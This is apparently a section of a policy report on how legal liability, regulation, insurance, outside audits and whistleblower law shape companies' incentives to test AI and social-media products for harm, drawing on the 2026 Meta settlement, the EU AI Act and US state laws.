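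The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) reports that the settlement requires Meta to give users under 18 a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6am, which only a parent can lift. Meta must also accept an independent auditor, who will have wide access to information and can take concerns directly to the states.

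Meta will pay the settlement over ten years, and the total depends on whether rivals such as TikTok and YouTube accept similar terms. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) puts Meta's 2025 revenue at $201 billion. If Meta pays the full $17.1 billion in equal yearly payments, each will be about three days of that revenue. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial* (2026) describes an earlier Los Angeles verdict in which a jury awarded one young woman $6 million against Meta and Google. Both companies said they would appeal.

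OPB's *Verdicts against Meta and Google may bring a new era of big tech accountability* (2026) cites a count of more than 4,000 pending cases about addictive design against 166 companies. Katharina Kopp of the Center for Digital Democracy, a campaign group, objects that fines leave the business unchanged. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so holding young people's attention remains profitable, and Kopp (2026) says the penalty "does not change that calculation". The time limits partly address this objection by restricting use directly, but they apply only to minors.

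#### What carries over to chatbots

These cases concern recommendation systems, which choose what to show people from material others have posted. A 1996 US law, Section 230, protects platforms from most lawsuits over their users' posts. The states and the Los Angeles plaintiff got around it by suing over the product's design.

Chatbot companies may have less protection. *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* (Olson, 2026) cites legal experts who say that Section 230 doesn't cover AI models, because they create their own content. *Meta's Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) describes product-defect claims against OpenAI, Google and Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let such a claim against Character.AI go ahead, but the parties later settled, so the court never ruled on whether the chatbot was defective.

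The most direct parallel for AI companies is the use of internal research as evidence. Olson expects judges and juries to rely on the companies' records of warnings, tests and product decisions. But Mercury's results can't show whether a chatbot makes people lonely, so anyone suing over that would need evidence about chatbots.

### When it pays not to look

Suppose a test for some harm costs $1 million, the harm is present with probability 0.3, and fixing it would cost $20 million. Assume that the test always finds the harm if it is there, that the company fixes whatever it finds, and that the fix prevents any claims. Let L be the amount the company expects to pay in claims if the harm is present and nobody looks for it. Then the average costs are:

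testing: 1 + 0.3 × 20 = $7 million

not testing: 0.3 × L

Testing pays only if L is more than 7 / 0.3, or about $23.3 million.

L can be much smaller than the harm itself. If the harm costs people $100 million, but they have only a 15% chance of winning that amount in court, L is $15 million. Testing would cost $7 million and prevent all of the $30 million in expected harm, but the company still saves $2.5 million on average by not testing. People who don't know that an AI system affected them, such as the benefits claimants, can't sue, so they add nothing to L.

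Delay reduces L further. Olson points out that big penalties take years to arrive. If a company discounts future money at 10% a year and expects to pay in eight years, the claims would have to reach about $50 million to be worth $23.3 million today. The manager who skips the test may also have left the company before it pays.

A finding can also increase what the company owes for past harm by helping earlier victims prove their cases. The second row of the table adds $10 million for this, and the rest of the table shows the effect of changing the law. Figures are average costs in millions of dollars.

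| Situation | Not testing | Testing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4.5 | 7 |
| A finding adds $10 million in claims for past harm | 4.5 | 10 |
| As above, and liability for what a company should have known doubles the chance of a successful claim to 30% | 9 | 10 |
| As above, but the law protects good-faith research, which removes the extra $10 million | 9 | 7 |
| Starting point, with a legal duty to test and a 30% chance of a $10 million fine for not testing | 7.5 | 7 |

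Protecting research works best when combined with liability for what the company should have known. Protection alone returns the company to the first row, where it still doesn't test. Liability alone isn't enough here either, because the finding itself is so expensive.

The duty to test has a different weakness, because a company might satisfy it with a poor test that costs $100,000 and finds the harm one time in ten. The company's average cost, in millions of dollars, would be 0.1 + 0.3 × (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 15) = 4.75. That is cheaper than testing properly, so the duty works only if somebody checks the quality of the test.

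US courts already apply some of these rules. Negligence law generally covers dangers that a reasonable company would have discovered. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* describes how internal conduct in the Meta and Google cases served as evidence of such "constructive knowledge". A harm looks more obvious after it has happened, so a court could ask what harm hypotheses a competent team would have written down at the time. A company with few assets may still ignore even a large L because it could never pay.

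Federal evidence rules generally stop plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove that a product was defective, but courts often still admit the investigation that led to the repair. A 2005 federal law gives hospitals broader protection. The analyses of mistakes that they send to recognised patient-safety organisations are confidential, though courts can still obtain patients' original records. A similar law for AI could protect a company's analysis without hiding the logs. It would need to require companies to act on serious findings, or a company could use it to keep a known danger secret.

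### Have companies cut back their research?

The evidence that legal risk makes companies look less for harms is mainly about Meta, and much of it is allegation. *Google's Slap on the Wrist, New Meta Whistleblowers Make Waves*, a newsletter from the campaign group Tech Oversight, summarises a *Washington Post* investigation into what happened after Frances Haugen, an employee, leaked internal research in 2021. Meta's lawyers were reportedly told to use attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, to conceal sensitive studies, and its researchers were reportedly told to avoid words such as "illegal". A former virtual reality researcher, when asked what share of children came to harm, told the US Senate that Meta "would not allow me to conduct that research", according to another Tech Oversight newsletter, *the jury is asking about punitive damages read into that*.

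MLex (2026) reports a related accusation from the Oakland trial, where the states claimed that Meta's in-house lawyers had improperly pressed researchers to change findings and that Meta was "scrubbing" its records to hide this. At the settlement hearing, the judge raised concerns about how Meta was handling privilege. Neither report amounts to a finding that Meta destroyed evidence.

A senior Meta analyst gave a more sympathetic reason for secrecy. He testified in Tennessee that the company shouldn't publish its user research, because the Haugen leak had shown how easily others could misrepresent it (Law360, *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*). This fear is reasonable, but it is an equally good reason to publish the methods and data alongside the results. Fear of lawsuits is also unlikely to fully explain Meta's behavior. The company stopped Mercury before the leak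 and before the states sued, when bad publicity was probably the more immediate concern.

There is less evidence about AI companies. The National CIO Review's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* reports researchers' concern that companies will do less research on harm to users if the findings create liability, but describes no study that a company cancelled for this reason. The parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and two months later, in October 2025, the company published its estimates of how many users were in distress. It may have wanted to show that it was acting responsibly, which is one way a lawsuit can encourage research. Better evidence would come from counting the harm studies that companies start, finish and publish, before and after major lawsuits.

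### What the law requires in December 2026

#### The European Union

The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment passed that year postponed them until 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as toys and lifts, they start on 2 August 2028.

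| Duty | Who has it | What it involves | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Developers of high-risk systems | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and rights throughout the system's life, and test against measures and thresholds set beforehand | From the dates above |
| Rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Public bodies, companies providing public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance | Before first use, describe who may be harmed, how, and what the organisation will do about it, then notify the regulator | From 2 December 2027 |
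| Monitoring after release (Article 72) | Developers of high-risk systems | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life | In practice, from the dates above |
| Incident reports (Article 73) | Developers of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them, 10 days after a death, and 2 days for widespread harm or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice, from the dates above |
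| Duties for the most capable general-purpose models (Article 55) | Developers of those models | Evaluate the model, reduce risks on a large scale, and report serious incidents without undue delay | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

The monitoring and incident duties weren't postponed, but they apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't take effect until the later dates. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030.

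The benefits office's model would probably count as high-risk, because the Act's list covers systems that help public bodies grant, reduce or withdraw benefits. The office would then have to consider claimants in its rights assessment before using the model. A general chatbot isn't high-risk just because people ask it about their health. Article 55 applies if its model is powerful enough, but a harm to a few hundred users may not count as a large-scale risk.

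Liability law changes sooner, because the EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the company knew about it. A company may escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but choosing not to look is no defence. In the earlier example, this raises L for a company that doesn't look. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not a late benefit payment.

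#### US states

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the damage from a single incident, much as OpenAI's governance framework defines systemic risk, but the law counts serious injuries as well as deaths. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither law targets the slow or scattered harms that an A/B test misses.

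California's SB 243, also in force since January 2026, comes closer. Operators of companion chatbots, which are designed to meet users' social needs, must have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number will measure how often the safeguard operated, but not what happened to those users.

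Under some state rules, testing can help a company defend itself. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, let courts consider whether an employer tested a hiring system for bias, how good the tests were and what the employer did about the results, so an employer that never tested has a weaker defence. Texas's 2026 law offers a defence to companies that discover a violation through their own testing, including red teaming. But the law mainly bans building AI with the intention of causing specified harms, so a careless company faces little risk of liability under it.

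#### Federal bills

Congress has passed no comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

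The third, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That liability could matter most to people harmed by a system they have never used, although they would still have to find out that it had harmed them. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

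### Customers and insurers

A customer can ask for evidence without waiting for a law. Ho and colleagues describe a leading law school that was about to buy a generative AI product when it noticed that the contract banned any "test or review" of the system. The vendor removed the restriction after last-minute negotiations. The school may have had more influence than it expected, or the clause may have been standard wording that the vendor didn't care much about. A buyer that didn't read the contract would have given up the right to test or review the system.

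The hospital could ask its vendor for the right to test the summary tool on its own patients, notice of every new version, and reports of errors at other hospitals. But customers often push for adoption rather than testing. Ho and colleagues note that clients press companies to adopt generative AI because they expect lower costs and faster work. They also describe a leading law firm that tried an AI assistant for more than a year, apparently without rigorously measuring what it achieved.

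US federal agencies have firmer obligations. Rules that the White House budget office issued in 2025 require an agency to test high-impact AI under realistic conditions before using it, write an impact assessment, have someone independent within the agency review that assessment, and monitor the system afterwards. Its contracts must not prevent this. The rules have survived a change of administration in much the same form. Ho and colleagues still consider them incomplete, and see independence and funding as the main problems. Government purchasing is the most promising kind of customer pressure for people like the benefits claimants, because an agency answers to the public as well as to the people who use its software.

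Insurers could in principle reward testing with lower premiums. In the first row of the table, an insurer covering the company would expect to pay $4.5 million in claims, so it could offer a discount of about that much if the company tested and fixed the harm. That discount is still less than the $7 million cost. Insurance can't make testing worth more than the liability it covers, but it can make a company pay for a distant cost this year, through its premium. If an insurer charges every customer the same premium, insurance weakens the incentive to test.

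Some insurers are avoiding AI risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. An uninsured company has to pay its own claims, which gives it a reason to test, but victims have less to recover if it goes bankrupt. Other firms are trying to sell specialised cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, launched in 2025, combines insurance with a standard and audits. Insurers normally set prices using years of past claims, but there are few for AI, so these premiums probably reflect judgement more than evidence about which tests prevent harm.

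### Outside evaluators and whistleblowers

Publishing a fault in a company's product can lead the company to fix it. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) followed up an earlier study that named three companies whose face-analysis software often misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women. All three released new versions within about seven months, and their error rates for those women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Two companies that the first study hadn't tested had error rates of 22.5% and 31.4% for the same group. The companies weren't chosen at random, so other differences between the named and untested companies may explain part of the gap in their error rates. The fault was also easy to measure from outside the companies, unlike most downstream harm.

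The comparison by Reuel and colleagues suggested that outsiders often report their evaluations in more detail than developers do. But outsiders usually can't see logs, run experiments on users or contact the people affected. Since October 2025, the EU's Digital Services Act has allowed approved researchers to request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines, a category that includes Facebook and Instagram but not every chatbot.

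Evaluators also risk losing their accounts or being sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) notes that terms of service meant to stop misuse can also prohibit tests for harm. It asks companies to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow disclosure rules, or suspend their accounts. Such a promise is useful but fragile, since the company usually decides what counts as good faith and can withdraw the promise. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting such research from a copyright rule, finding that the obstacles came mainly from companies' control of their platforms and not from the rule.

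Employees can reveal what outsiders can't see. Ortutay traces the investigation that led to the states' lawsuit to 2021 newspaper reports that drew on Haugen's documents. The settlement came five years later. If the accounts of what Meta did afterwards are right, the leak also made later research harder, so a company shouldn't depend on leaks to expose its failures.

The law protects some of these employees. California's SB 53 bars large developers from punishing staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and requires developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. An employee worried that a chatbot makes users lonely would probably have to rely on other laws. The EU's general whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but someone at a company selling benefits software has few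 breaches to report until the Act's duties for high-risk systems start. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report specific dangers to public safety or health.

### Do mandates only produce paperwork?

Critics of mandatory assessment argue that a company will produce whatever document the law asks for and change nothing. Evidence from New York City gives this some support. Since July 2023, the city's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, which the law also requires. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, so the researchers couldn't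 tell how many of the others were breaking it.

Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies. New York's experience may therefore be better evidence about weakly enforced mandates than about mandates in general. The EU may face a similar difficulty, because developers of most high-risk systems outside biometrics will assess their own compliance.

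The best evidence on the other side comes from mandatory pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Normally each factory chose and paid its auditor, and auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. In the second year, the researchers also paid the auditors for accuracy.

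These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution, even though the legal duty was the same under both arrangements. The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show which change mattered most. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than loneliness or a late diagnosis, so an AI regulator would need records or samples of cases that a second evaluator could examine.

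Meta's new auditor is partly protected by the right to speak to the states, but *Meta pledges to overhaul kids' safety protections, pay $17 billion* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Meta will hire the auditor itself. The settlement also requires Meta to respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. This promise is useful but easy to game, because a company can respond quickly without solving the problem. The auditor could check whether the problems were solved by reading a random sample of the reports and asking the teenagers who sent them what happened next.
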